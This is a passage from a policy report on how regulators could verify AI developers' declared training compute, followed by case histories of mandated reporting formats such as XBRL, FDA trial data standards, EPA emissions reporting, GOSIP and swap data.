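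A company might underreport the total computing power used to train a model, or fail to declare the model at all. In their study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues suggest checks for both.

### Comparing two estimates of the same run

The study's simplest check is to make each company report two estimates of the computing power used, one calculated from the model and one from the chips. The two normally agree within a factor of two. For 23 models whose developers had published enough detail, they typically differed by a factor of about 1.4. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. If the gap was smaller but still unusual, an official could ask for the numbers behind each estimate.

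A factor of ten is a very generous limit, because the American threshold is only ten times the European one. The study also recommends combining the two estimates with a harmonic mean, which is questionable because this kind of average leans towards the lower number. A company with estimates of 7×10^24 and 1.4×10^25 FLOP would get 9.3×10^24 and stay under the European threshold, while an ordinary average would put it over, at 1.05×10^25. It would be better to find out why the estimates differ.

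An official could also check the reported compute against the model's test scores, since more compute generally produces a better model. If the model scored far higher than its reported compute would suggest, the official could investigate. But better training methods would also raise the scores, so high scores alone wouldn't prove that the company had underreported its compute.

Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing a company's own figures cannot detect fraud. To verify the figures directly, the regulator or a trusted third party would need access to the hardware.

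### An audit of one training run

The 82-day run described earlier shows how much an auditor could learn. The company declares 8.4×10^25 FLOP for a model with 7×10^11 parameters and 2×10^13 training tokens. It reports using 30,000 H100s, or 59 million chip-hours, at 40 per cent utilisation. The data centre's meter recorded 68 gigawatt-hours during the run.

The declared total matches the one calculated from the parameters and tokens. It also matches the one calculated from the chip-hours if utilisation was 40 per cent. Any utilisation from 20 to 60 per cent is plausible for a large run, so an auditor with only the chip-hours could only narrow the total to between 4.2×10^25 and 1.26×10^26.

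The electricity figure helps to check the chip-hours. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training Energy Estimation* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) analyses the power use of servers with eight H100s each. In a 64-server run training a model the size of GPT-3, each server drew 7.67 kilowatts on average, well below its rated maximum of 10.2. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar median of 7.92 kilowatts for one server training a language model.

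Some of the metered electricity goes to cooling and other overheads. If the building uses 1.2 times as much electricity as its servers, the servers used about 56.7 gigawatt-hours. Dividing by 7.67 kilowatts per server gives 7.4 million server-hours, or 59 million chip-hours, which matches the company's figure. An auditor who used the servers' rated maximum power instead would get only 44 million chip-hours and might wrongly conclude that a quarter of the chip-hours were missing.

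The match is less exact than it looks. Newkirk and colleagues predicted a server's power with an average error of 11.4 per cent, compared with 27 to 37 per cent for methods that use the rated maximum. An error of 11.4 per cent would put the chip-hours between 53 and 67 million. If the auditor also had to guess the overhead ratio, and allowed for values from 1.1 to 1.4, the range would widen to between 45 and 73 million.

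| Evidence the auditor uses | What the auditor has to assume | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters and tokens | Both figures are true | 8.4×10^25 FLOP |
| Chip-hours and utilisation logs | Utilisation of 35–45% | 7.4×10^25 to 9.5×10^25 |
| Chip-hours alone | Utilisation of 20–60% | 4.2×10^25 to 1.26×10^26 |
| Electricity alone | Utilisation of 20–60%, overhead of 1.1–1.4, 11.4% error in server power | 3.2×10^25 to 1.6×10^26 |

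Every row is above the European threshold, so the AI Office could be fairly confident that the model was covered. California would need the utilisation logs, because the last two ranges include its threshold of 10^26. Most of the uncertainty comes from utilisation, which accounts for a factor of three. The uncertainty may be larger than the table shows, since 11.4 per cent is an average error and the measurements covered only a few kinds of server.

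Some honest companies will declare figures that don't match the number of operations their chips performed, because the figures leave out recomputation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2025 report, gives the example of a company that declares a run of 10^25 FLOP although its chips performed 1.5×10^25. Utilisation figures also vary depending on whether they include recomputation, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes. An auditor who doesn't know whether a company's figure includes it could mistake an honest report for a false one.

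The meter must also cover only the equipment used for training. An electricity bill for the whole building would include servers that were idle or handling customers' requests. Latif and colleagues found that an idle server drew 1.86 kilowatts, about a quarter of what it drew in training.

### Evidence from outside the company

The company supplied most of the numbers in this audit. Its cloud provider could confirm the chip-hours from billing records. Erben and colleagues consider this technically feasible but legally difficult, partly because about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe. They suggest that developers could voluntarily request the records as proof of compliance. The records are less independent if the developer and the cloud provider are closely linked or belong to the same company.

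Employees can reveal what no calculation would show, such as a large run that the company never declared. The study recommends secure, anonymous channels for staff at both developers and cloud providers, with protection from retaliation. The AI Act already applies the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive, and the study leaves the regulator to decide whether this is enough. Such channels cost little and cover both false totals and undeclared models, but they depend on someone knowing about the problem and being willing to report it.

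A regulator could look for undeclared training runs by keeping a database of large computing clusters and their owners. It could start with public announcements, such as Meta's plan to acquire 350,000 H100s, and add compulsory registration or chip makers' sales data. Erben and colleagues also mention satellite images and energy tracking, but would use intrusive monitoring only as a last resort, for high-risk companies suspected of persistent fraud. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) already provides outside estimates of the computing capacity available to five leading developers.

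A regulator that knows a company's capacity can also use a check called compute accounting. It adds up all the computing the company reports and compares the total with what the company's chips could have done. If the difference is too small for a large training run, the company can't have hidden one. This check requires the kind of company-wide log that Dean and Larsen propose.

The accounting has to be very complete to be useful at the European threshold. At 40 per cent utilisation, 100,000 H100s would perform about 2.8×10^26 FLOP in 82 days. If the company accounted for 95 per cent of this, the remaining 5 per cent would still be 1.4×10^25 FLOP, enough to train a model that the AI Act covers but far too little to train one above 10^26 FLOP.

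Power meters may eventually help show what the chips were doing. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models a facility whose operator claims to be serving customers but might be training a model instead. In the simulation, training makes power use rise and fall at regular intervals, while serving customers doesn't. Newkirk and colleagues observed a similar pattern in real language-model training. However, Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection would raise false alarms.

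### Reporting before training begins

A regulator that receives a forecast before a training run can compare it with the company's final report. Erben and colleagues considered six points at which a company might first notify the regulator, from planning its infrastructure, 3 to 12 months before training, to finishing the run. Early on, the company has only a rough idea of how much compute it will use, but if it waits until the end, when it knows exactly, the regulator has lost the chance to prepare.

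The study's chosen point is "pre-training resource commitment", when the company has settled the model's configuration and assigned the chips but has not yet started the main run. The study is inconsistent about when this happens. Its main text puts it a few days to two weeks before training, but its summary recommends notifying three to four weeks before.

The company could report its estimation method, the shortest and longest likely training times, and a timetable, as well as its planned chips and expected utilisation. If the final account showed half the planned chip-hours, the official could ask why, though there might be an innocent explanation, such as a cancelled stage.

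A company that trains a model continuously has no single moment when it commits to the training. The study suggests that such a company give notice when it commits to a programme of training that it expects to pass the threshold within a set period.

### Checks built into the hardware

Ansari sorted 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling AI computing by how ready they are. A few appear at more than one level because some versions are easier to build than others.

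| Readiness | Monitoring and verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud billing records; software that recognises training, if the cloud provider cooperates; rough power monitoring; trade data; physical inspection | Cutting off cloud customers; export controls; licensing based on companies' reports |
| Near term, with engineering work | Checks on customers' identity; locating chips with software; chip registries; security certificates from existing chips | Limits on cluster size; wider controls on chip production |
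| Needs research and development | Counting operations on the chip; secure proof of what a chip ran; proof of training; a separate tamper-resistant processor | Off-switches in chips; remote disabling; licences enforced by the chip |
| Speculative | Training runs that need cryptographic approval from several parties | Networking limits built into chips |

National regulators can do a lot with the methods in the first row. Software has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested it against users who don't cooperate. Physical inspections need no new technology, but they take a lot of staff and can't monitor continuously. The ratings are Ansari's own judgement, based on published work, so they may miss progress inside chip companies.

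The most direct check would be a trustworthy counter on every chip (third row). Nvidia's H100 already has counters for floating-point operations, but they are for finding faults and are not secure enough for a regulator to rely on. Ansari cites an estimate that secure on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

A simple counter would also include operations that the counting rule excludes. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a more elaborate system, in which a secure processor gives each intermediate result a "receipt" showing how much computation went into it. Adding up the receipts, back to the start of training, would give the total for the finished model. According to the research Ansari surveys, nobody has yet built a working on-chip meter for this purpose.

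In proof of training, the developer saves sealed records during the run, and an inspector later repeats selected parts to see whether the results match. *ReplayAudit* (2026) tested the recording step on a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. Recording 100 training steps added 1.5 seconds to a run of 87.5 seconds, or 1.73 per cent. Checking five of the steps would take about a twentieth of the resources needed to check them all, though this estimate rests partly on assumed figures. The small slowdown from recording is promising, but the test was tiny compared with a frontier training run.

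### What a checkable form would contain

For now, the most practical improvement is for companies to itemise the computing power they report and back the figures with records. Each stage of training needs its own entries because utilisation and the number of operations per token can differ greatly between stages.

| Field | What an official could do with it | Record the company would keep |
|---|---|---|
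| Active parameters, and tokens processed including repeats | Estimate compute from the model | Model settings and training logs |
| Type and number of chips, and chip-hours | Estimate compute from the hardware | Job logs and cloud invoices |
| Number format and peak speed | Repeat the company's calculation | Training settings and chip data sheet |
| Utilisation, its definition, and any recomputation | Explain a gap between the two estimates | Logs of training speed |
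| Electricity, where the company measured it, and the overhead ratio | Check the chip-hours | Meter readings |
| Operations counted and left out, by category | Recalculate under a different counting rule | Calculations and assumptions |
| Start and end dates, and the data centre's operator | Ask someone else to confirm the chip-hours | Contract with the operator |
| Reference number for the model | Compare the forecast with the final account | Earlier notifications |

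For reinforcement learning, the company would need to report the tokens the model generated separately from the tokens used to update it. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators accept averages and total running time instead of a log for every chip, because in a cluster of 100,000 chips some hardware fails about every 30 minutes. The company could keep the detailed logs in case an auditor asked for them.

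The EU's Model Documentation Form already has fields for chip-days, electricity and total compute. Adding fields for utilisation, active parameters, tokens processed and a breakdown by stage would let officials repeat most of the audit above. They would also need the data centre operator's name to get confirmation from outside the company.

Companies may object most to the first row, since details of a model's design are usually more sensitive than those of its hardware. Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method partly for this reason. But without the first row, the regulator would have no second estimate to compare. An independent auditor could examine the figures in that row privately and tell the regulator only how much the two estimates differ.

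## Which mandated reporting formats took hold, and how?

US regulators have made companies use standard formats to report financial accounts, drug trials and greenhouse gas emissions. In each case, most of the companies covered came to file in the required format, but this took from about four years to more than a decade. The data still contain errors and inconsistencies. The greenhouse gas programme is the closest parallel to reporting training compute, because companies calculate a physical quantity by prescribed methods. Its future is also the least certain, since the government proposed in 2025 to end most of it.

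### Financial statements

Companies that sell shares to the American public file their accounts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Before 2009, nearly all of them filed only text. Investors who wanted to compare companies often paid a data service to do it, and copying numbers from text into spreadsheets introduced human error, as Davis Wright Tremaine (2009) pointed out when the SEC changed its rules.

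The new format, eXtensible Business Reporting Language (XBRL), gives each number a tag from a standard list. A company's revenue might carry the tag "Revenues", along with the currency and the dates it covers. A program can then collect the same item from thousands of filings.

People outside the SEC developed the format. Charles Hoffman, an accountant, began work on it in 1998 with support from the American Institute of CPAs, the accountants' professional body. An international consortium later took it over, and its American branch, XBRL US, wrote the list of tags for US accounting rules under a contract with the SEC. Since 2010 the foundation that oversees the accounting rules has maintained the list, so new tags are easier to publish when a rule changes.

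The SEC began with a voluntary trial. Its *XBRL Voluntary Financial Reporting Program on the EDGAR System* (2005) let companies submit tagged data alongside their ordinary filings, which remained the official version. In 2006 the SEC offered volunteers faster reviews, but only a small minority of companies ever took part. Those that did were better prepared later. Compliance Week reported that they already knew how to tag their accounts, while other companies might find the experience "a bit bewildering".

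The SEC's *Interactive Data to Improve Financial Reporting* (2009) then required companies to use XBRL, starting with about 500 of the largest. A decade later, the SEC used a similar schedule to move the tags from a separate file into the readable document.

| Value of the company's publicly held shares | Separate tagged file from | Tags inside the document from |
|---|---|---|
| Over $5 billion | June 2009 | June 2019 |
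| $700 million to $5 billion | June 2010 | June 2019 |
| $75 million to $700 million | June 2011 | June 2020 |
| Under $75 million | June 2011 | June 2021 |

The schedule also phased in the work within each company. In its first year under the mandate, a company could tag each footnote to its accounts as a single block of text. After that, it had to tag the individual amounts in the footnotes too. The SEC allowed an extra 30 days for the first filing at each stage, according to Cooley's *SEC posts mandatory XBRL release*.

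Foreign companies that use international accounting rules were supposed to start filing tagged reports in 2011. They could not, because the SEC did not approve a list of tags for those rules until 2017.

### Filing on time and filing correctly

Companies had good reason to file their data in XBRL. If a company missed an XBRL filing, Cooley explains, the SEC would treat it as behind on its reports, so it could not use the short registration forms that let established companies sell new shares quickly. Some of its shareholders would also lose a common way of reselling unregistered shares. These penalties lasted only until the company supplied the data.

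The SEC was much more lenient about mistakes. A company faced limited legal liability for errors during its first two years of tagging if it had tried in good faith to comply and corrected the errors promptly. This protection ended for everyone on 31 October 2014, according to the Journal of Accountancy. Executives did not have to certify the tagged data, and companies did not have to have an auditor check it.

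This got companies to file but did less for accuracy. A 2010 study by Roger Debreceny and colleagues found that about a quarter of the first round of about 400 filings contained numbers that did not add up. Many errors involved plus and minus signs. If a company spends $50 million on equipment, its printed cash flow statement shows the amount in brackets to show that money left the company. But the XBRL tag already means "payments", so the correct entry is plus 50 million. If an employee copies the brackets as a minus sign, any program that reads the file will treat the $50 million as money received.

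In a 2013 study, Du, Vasarhelyi and Zheng examined more than 4,500 filings with errors and found that companies made fewer errors per filing as they gained experience. XBRL US later published free automatic checks that companies can run before they file.

Company-specific tags were a harder problem. A company may create its own tag if nothing on the standard list fits an item, which is sometimes necessary because an insurer and a mining company have little in common. But software can't compare companies using a tag that only one of them uses. In 2011 Debreceny and colleagues found that about 40 per cent of the custom tags they examined duplicated something already on the list. In 2014 SEC staff reported that large companies were using fewer custom tags, while some smaller ones still relied on them heavily.

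The errors and custom tags deterred the people the data was meant for. In a 2012 study at Columbia University, Harris and Morsfield found that fewer than 10 per cent of the investors they surveyed were using XBRL data. Data services, academics and the SEC's own staff have since made more use of it.

### Cost, and the move to a single document

The SEC originally expected the average company to spend about $27,000 and 247 hours a year on XBRL over the first three years, according to the Journal of Accountancy. Prices then fell as specialist firms competed for the work. In surveys by the American Institute of CPAs, the average cost for small companies was about $10,000 a year in 2014 and about $5,500 in 2017.

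Staff time has not fallen as clearly. PolicyRisk's *SEC Eyes Extension for Interactive Financial Data Filings from 8,000 Firms* (2025), a summary of an SEC notice, gives about 53 hours for each submission. A company that files four times a year would therefore need about 212 hours a year, not far below the original estimate, although companies now tag more of their accounts.

Companies originally duplicated some of the work by preparing a readable document for people and a tagged copy for software, and the numbers in the two did not always match. The SEC's *Inline XBRL Filing of Tagged Data* (2018) required them to put the tags inside the readable document, which eliminated the second copy. Readers can now click on a number to see its tag, though a company can still choose the wrong one. The SEC expected the change to improve the data and reduce costs over time.

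The smallest companies made this change in 2021, 16 years after the voluntary trial began. The SEC has also extended XBRL to other organisations, including mutual funds and insurance companies, according to XBRL US, and still updates the tags every year.

### Clinical trial data

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States sends the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of its trials, including data on each patient. Companies used to organise this data as they liked. One might record a patient's sex as 1 or 2 and another as M or F, so the FDA's reviewers had to work out each company's system before they could study the drug.

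The Clinical Data Interchange Standards Consortium (CDISC), a nonprofit that began as a group of volunteers in the late 1990s, wrote a common format. Many of its members work for drug companies or their suppliers. CDISC's standard for human trials fixes the names of the datasets, the columns in each and many of the permitted values. The demographics dataset, for example, has one row per patient and records sex as M or F. A related standard covers animal studies.

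From 2004, the FDA encouraged companies to use the standard, but many kept their own formats. A 2012 law allowed the agency to make electronic formats compulsory by issuing guidance, as long as it gave at least two years' notice. The FDA published the guidance in December 2014. It applied to studies that started after 17 December 2016 if the company used them in an application to sell a drug. For certain studies of drugs still in development, the cutoff was a year later.

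Using the start date was sensible because a company decides how to record its data when it designs a trial, and converting the data later is expensive. But it also made the changeover slow, since a company that started a trial in November 2016 and finished it in 2022 could still submit the results in its own format.

### The power to refuse an application

The FDA could refuse an application whose study data did not follow the standards. The Pink Sheet's *FDA Submission Clock Ticking For Standardized Electronic Study Data* told drug companies that the agency would do so. However, in the FDA's *eCTD Study Data Standards Webinar Oct 2016* (2016), officials confirmed that they had the power but did not want to use it over data formats. They planned instead to have software reject faulty submissions on arrival.

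The FDA switched on the checks on 15 September 2021, nearly five years after the standards became compulsory. *FDA Offers Technical Rejection Criteria for Study Data* (Brennan, 2016) had reported that the agency would give companies 30 days' notice before the checks took effect. In May 2018 the FDA was still warning that it "may" refuse faulty submissions, and in January 2019 it changed this to "will not accept".

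Cytel's *Watch out, the FDA Rejection Criteria are Now in Place*, by a company that analyses trial data, describes three checks:

- The submission must include a small file with the study's start date, so that the software can tell whether the standards apply.
- The company must label its standard datasets, and the files that describe them, correctly.
- The submission must include certain core files, such as the demographics dataset and a file that defines the variables.

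A company whose submission fails must correct it and send it again, and the FDA does not start its review until it has accepted the application. If a drug would earn $1 billion a year, each week of delay costs about $19 million in sales, far more than preparing the data properly, so the FDA has little need for fines.

The checks are also basic. They confirm, for example, that the demographics dataset exists, but not that the patients' ages in it are correct. The FDA has longer lists of rules for the contents, and its reviewers raise any violations with the company later.

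Even correct submissions can differ. A company can put information that the standard doesn't cover into a supplementary dataset, under names it chooses, which causes much the same trouble as a custom XBRL tag. The FDA also supports several versions of the standards, so two trials in a single application may follow different ones. Companies explain their choices in a reviewer's guide, which FDA staff have to read.

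Companies submit the datasets in a file format from the 1980s that limits column names to eight characters. In 2025 the FDA asked for comments on a modern replacement.

Despite these problems, the standard had an advantage that XBRL lacked at first. The FDA's reviewers needed the data to do their jobs and could send back a submission they couldn't use. Most investors, by contrast, could keep buying their data from the same services as before.

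### Greenhouse gas emissions

In late 2007 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to make large emitters report their greenhouse gas emissions. The EPA wrote the format itself, drawing on methods that states, industry groups and voluntary programmes already used. It issued the rule in October 2009, companies began collecting data in January 2010, and the first reports were due in September 2011. This took less than four years, partly because earlier pollution rules had already led many power plants to install monitors in their chimneys.

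The programme covers industrial sites that emit at least 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or the equivalent in other gases. It also covers suppliers of fuel and industrial gases and sites that inject carbon dioxide underground (J. J. Keller, *EPA extends 2025 GHG reporting deadline*, 2026). About 8,200 large emitters must report (Chemnick, *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement*, 2026).

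Each industry has its own calculation rules. For ordinary fuel burning, the EPA set out four methods, called tiers, which need progressively better measurements.

| Tier | What the company measures | Standard values it takes from the EPA's tables | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amount of fuel | Heat in each unit of fuel; carbon dioxide for each unit of heat | Smaller boilers and furnaces |
| 2 | Amount of fuel and its heat content | Carbon dioxide for each unit of heat | Sites that regularly test their fuel; many larger units burning gas or oil |
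| 3 | Amount of fuel and its carbon content | None for the fuel's composition | Larger units burning other fuels |
| 4 | Carbon dioxide in the chimney, continuously | None | Large units that already have suitable monitors |

Suppose a factory burns 465 million cubic feet of natural gas in a year. Under Tier 1, it uses the EPA's standard heat content of 1,026 British thermal units (Btu) per cubic foot, which gives 477,090 million Btu. At the standard emission factor of 53.06 kilograms of carbon dioxide per million Btu, that is 25,314 tonnes. If the factory tests its gas and finds only 1,000 Btu per cubic foot, Tier 2 gives 24,673 tonnes. Only the Tier 1 figure is above the reporting threshold, so the result depends on the tier used, much as Fennimore's total depends on what it counts.

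The EPA limits companies' freedom to choose whichever method is convenient. A company generally can't use Tier 1 for a very large boiler, or if it already gets regular test results for its fuel. It must also report which tier it used, so readers can tell whether a figure came from a standard table or a chimney monitor. On the EU's form, by contrast, each AI company explains in its own words how it got its figure.

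### Forms that check the arithmetic

Companies file through a website, the Electronic Greenhouse Gas Reporting Tool. APA Engineering's *EPA Extends 2025 Greenhouse Gas Reporting Deadline to October 30, 2026* confirms that it is still the filing system. A company can type its data into forms for its industry or upload a file in the EPA's published format.

The software flags missing entries and unlikely values before the company submits its report. The EPA then runs more checks, including comparing the report with the site's earlier reports and with those from similar sites. If something looks wrong, officials contact the company, which normally has 45 days to correct the report or explain why it is right.

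The EPA considered requiring independent auditors but decided to check the reports itself. A company representative certifies each one. A false report can therefore go unnoticed if its numbers look plausible, and so could a false compute total that is internally consistent. A reporting violation breaches the Clean Air Act and can bring penalties of more than $100,000 a day.

Some companies objected that reporting the numbers behind their calculations, such as how much they produced, would reveal trade secrets. The EPA could not promise confidentiality, because the Clean Air Act requires it to make emissions data public. In 2014 it added a tool that checks the sensitive numbers a company enters and calculates emissions from them. The EPA keeps the resulting emissions and a summary of the checks, but not the inputs. A similar tool would suit compute reports quite well, since developers are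 more protective of parameter and token counts than of total compute.

The EPA used the data to compile the national emissions inventory. The Environmental Data & Governance Initiative, an outside research group, analysed it in *Trends and Accountability in EPA Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program Data* (2026) to show who was responsible for emissions. In 2022, Congress based a methane charge on the oil and gas reports.

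### A better method can raise the total

In 2024 the EPA changed how oil and gas companies calculate their methane emissions. Methane leaks from wells, pipes and equipment, and is much harder to estimate than the carbon dioxide from a boiler. The new rules added sources that companies had not counted before and relied more on measurements.

Companies expected their reported totals to rise even if they leaked no more gas. *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data* (Santarsiero, 2026) quotes an analyst who told a private industry meeting in 2023 that the revision would be a "major PR headache". In 2025 a consultant predicted that some companies' reported methane could rise by four to ten times. Another consultant put the increase at roughly 16 per cent in 2026. EQT, a large gas producer, gave the revised rule as one reason its reported emissions rose in 2025.

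Santarsiero reports that the industry urged the EPA to keep the reporting programme but weaken this method, citing documents that the National Security Archive, a research institute, obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. A company can accept a duty to report for years and still fight hard over the counting rule. Because that rule may change, an official comparing two years of data needs to know which method each figure used.

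### The proposal to end most reporting

The EPA's *Reconsideration of the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program*, proposed on 16 September 2025, would end reporting for 46 of the programme's 47 industry categories after they report their 2024 data. In the remaining category, oil and gas, it would end reporting for local gas distribution and suspend it for the rest of the industry until the 2034 reporting year.

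Oil and gas gets different treatment because of the methane charge. In March 2025 Congress blocked the EPA's rule for collecting the charge, and a law signed that July postponed the charge itself until 2034, according to an EPA fact sheet (2026). The agency would therefore bring back the reports when it needed them to calculate what companies owe. Most of the programme has weaker legal protection. According to Sidley's *EPA Proposes Overhaul of Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program*, the EPA created the programme under the Clean Air Act in response to an instruction in a 2008 spending law, and now argues that it has no continuing duty to collect most of the data.

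The EPA calls the programme costly and says it has no material benefit for health or the environment. The Attorneys General of 23 states (2025) supported the proposal, but many oil and gas companies publicly opposed a full repeal. APA Engineering counts more than 50,000 comments in total.

The proposal does not appear to have become final by early December 2026, so the duty to report remains in force. The only change so far came in February, when EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026) moved the deadline for 2025 data from 31 March to 30 October 2026 and left the rest of the proposal for later. The National Association of Manufacturers says in *EPA Pushes Back GHG Reporting Deadline as It Contemplates the Program’s Future* that it had asked for the delay.

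The EPA seems to have considered another extension since then. On 8 December Targeted News Service listed a comment letter from Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, opposing an extension for the 2025 data. It also listed one from the Petroleum Alliance of Oklahoma supporting the extension.

Meanwhile, some states are expanding their reporting programmes. Beveridge & Diamond's *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting* warns that companies may have to stay ready to file federal reports while also tracking state requirements. A company with factories in several states could have to follow more reporting formats than it did before the EPA tried to end the federal one.

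## Which mandated formats failed or had to be rebuilt, and why?

In 1995 the US government dropped a networking standard that it had required agencies to follow in their purchases for less than five years, because a rival standard already worked and most people preferred it. Companies that trade swaps had no rival format, so regulators kept the duty to report swaps but had to rewrite the fields. A list of the components inside a piece of software never became a general federal requirement, and since January 2026 each agency has decided for itself whether to ask for one.

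### GOSIP: a standard that agencies could avoid

In the 1980s, computers from different manufacturers often couldn't exchange data. Two sets of communication rules, or protocols, offered a solution. International committees were writing one, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI). Researchers funded by the US Defense Department had developed the other, TCP/IP, which the internet still uses.

The Commerce Department chose OSI and in August 1988 published the Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP), a selection of OSI protocols prepared by its standards institute, NIST. From 15 August 1990, federal agencies had to specify these protocols when they bought networking products that did an equivalent job, according to NIST's *Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP)* (1991). The first version covered email and file transfer.

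GOSIP is only partly comparable to compute reporting, because it governed what agencies bought and didn't require anyone to file reports. A network also becomes more useful as more people use it, while an official can learn something from a single compute report. But GOSIP does show that a format can fail when a government requires it before many people have used it.

The OSI committees were slow. IEEE Spectrum's *OSI*, a history of the project, attributes the delays to the project's openness, since anyone with an interest could take part and delegates argued even over the difference between "you will comply" and "you should comply". When computer engineers and telephone engineers disagreed about the basic design, the committees included both versions. The part of OSI that carries data reliably between two computers ended up with five variants, according to Maathuis and Smit's *The Battle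 Between Standards* (2003). A trade magazine reported in 1987 that fully testing one such protocol would take 100 million different scenarios.

TCP/IP was simpler than OSI and already running. The Defense Department had paid researchers to build it into Unix, an operating system that universities used widely, so many students learned it. Anyone could read the TCP/IP specifications for free, while people had to buy the OSI standards in individual paper copies.

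Agencies also needed networks before OSI products were ready. History of Computer Communications' *The NBS in Action* explains that the shortage of products and the confusing choice of protocols encouraged agencies to buy TCP/IP. Even the Corporation for Open Systems, a nonprofit set up to test OSI products, chose TCP/IP for its office network in 1987 because its computer supplier did not yet support OSI.

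OSI still trailed TCP/IP a year after the US government started requiring it. Worldwide spending on OSI products was $550 million in 1991, compared with about $1.2 billion for TCP/IP products, according to NIST's *TCP/IP or OSI?* (1992).

### How much did the waivers matter?

The head of an agency could waive the requirement if OSI would harm the agency's work or impose a major cost that savings elsewhere in government did not offset. In its guide for federal buyers, NIST said each agency would judge its own waiver requests and have to "police" its own actions. The agency had to send its decision to NIST, notify two congressional committees and publish a notice, but it didn't need outside approval.

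NIST expected agencies to grant waivers only in exceptional cases. No public count of the waivers granted appears to exist, so it is hard to say how much damage they did.

The standard allowed agencies to buy other protocols in addition to OSI "for the indefinite future", so an agency could order OSI software to satisfy the rule and still do its daily work over TCP/IP. By June 1992, NIST itself accepted buying TCP/IP alone for a few workstations that would join a large TCP/IP network, though it still recommended OSI for new networks. For larger additions to TCP/IP networks, it advised buying equipment that could handle both.

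In September 1993 NIST set up a panel of federal officials to review the policy. Bradner (1994) wrote in *Not Just GOSIP Anymore* that the panel had to examine the "disconcerting (to some) fact" that use of TCP/IP had kept growing. The panel's draft drew 81 comments. American organisations favoured it two to one and foreign ones opposed it three to one, according to NASA's *IETF29 FIRP Slides*, a presentation by panel member Milo Medin.

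The panel concluded in May 1994 that no single set of protocols met all of the government's needs. NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146-2* (1995) removed the requirement to specify GOSIP and let agencies choose among open, voluntary standards, including those developed by the internet's engineers.

### Why TCP/IP won

OSI had some technical advantages over TCP/IP. Its network addresses had 160 bits, while TCP/IP's had 32, enough for only about 4.3 billion addresses. NIST warned in 1992 that TCP/IP addresses were running out, and internet engineers later had to design longer ones. OSI's file transfer system could also do more than TCP/IP's. However, OSI's protocols were complicated and often slow, and suppliers who left out features to save money made products that didn't work well together.

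Timing is a better explanation. In a February 1994 comparison quoted by Maathuis and Smit, NIST wrote that the outcome might have been quite different if competitively priced OSI products had been widely available before TCP/IP became entrenched. Maathuis and Smit put more weight on quality, concluding that buyers chose the standard that was technically and economically better at the time, and did not get stuck with an inferior one because it came first.

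The two explanations are hard to separate. Maathuis and Smit rely mostly on judgements in trade magazines. One advantage they list for TCP/IP is that many people already knew how to use it, which was partly a result of its head start. Jakobs, in *Why Then Did the X.400 E-mail Standard Fail?*, argues that the usual explanations for success in standards battles don't explain why OSI's email system failed.

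Weak enforcement probably mattered less, as two mandates for TCP/IP suggest. On 1 January 1983 the Defense Department's research agency stopped supporting the old protocol on its network, so its contractors had to adopt TCP/IP to stay connected. In 1985 the National Science Foundation required TCP/IP at any university whose internet connection it paid for. Both funders required a protocol that already worked, and anyone who refused lost access to a useful network. Stricter enforcement of GOSIP might have made agencies buy more OSI software, but their staff would still have needed TCP/IP to communicate with everyone who used it.

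### Swap data: a duty without common fields

A swap is a contract in which two parties exchange payments. For example, one bank might pay a fixed interest rate on $100 million and receive a rate that varies with the market. Before the 2008 financial crisis, most swaps were private deals, and regulators couldn't see who owed what to whom. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 therefore required companies to report their swaps to databases called swap data repositories.

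The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates most swaps in the United States, issued its reporting rule in January 2012, and the largest dealers began reporting at the end of that year. Companies had to report each swap's "primary economic terms", which the CFTC defined circularly as all the data elements necessary to fully report the primary economic terms (CFTC, *Amendments to Swap Data Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements for Cleared Swaps*, 2016). An appendix listed minimum fields for each type of swap, but companies and repositories had a lot of freedom in how to fill them in.

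Such small differences make data hard to combine. If one repository records an interest rate as 2.5 and another records the same rate as 0.025, a program that reads both files will treat them as different rates. Officials can't correct millions of swaps by hand.

Counting the same deal more than once is a bigger problem. Suppose two banks agree on a $100 million swap and then pass it to a clearing house, a company that stands between traders and guarantees payment. The clearing house replaces the original swap with two new $100 million swaps, one with each bank. If the reports don't link the three contracts, an official may count $300 million of swaps, although only $200 million are still in force and all of it comes from one $100 million deal. The 2016 amendments clarified how companies should report swaps that go through a clearing house.

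The CFTC noticed the problem quickly. In March 2013 Commissioner Scott O'Malia said in a speech that the data was not usable in its current form. Staff could not even find the "London Whale" trades, on which JPMorgan had lost about $6 billion the year before.

Companies that traded across borders had to follow several countries' rules at once. Tarbert complained in *Statement of Chairman Heath P. Tarbert in Support of Final Rules* that some dealers faced "a byzantine maze of disparate data fields and reporting timetables" for a single swap.

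### Rebuilding the fields

The CFTC announced a full review in July 2017, according to a draft rule it approved in February 2020 (CFTC, 2020). It based its new rules on common identifiers and field definitions that international regulators published in 2017 and 2018.

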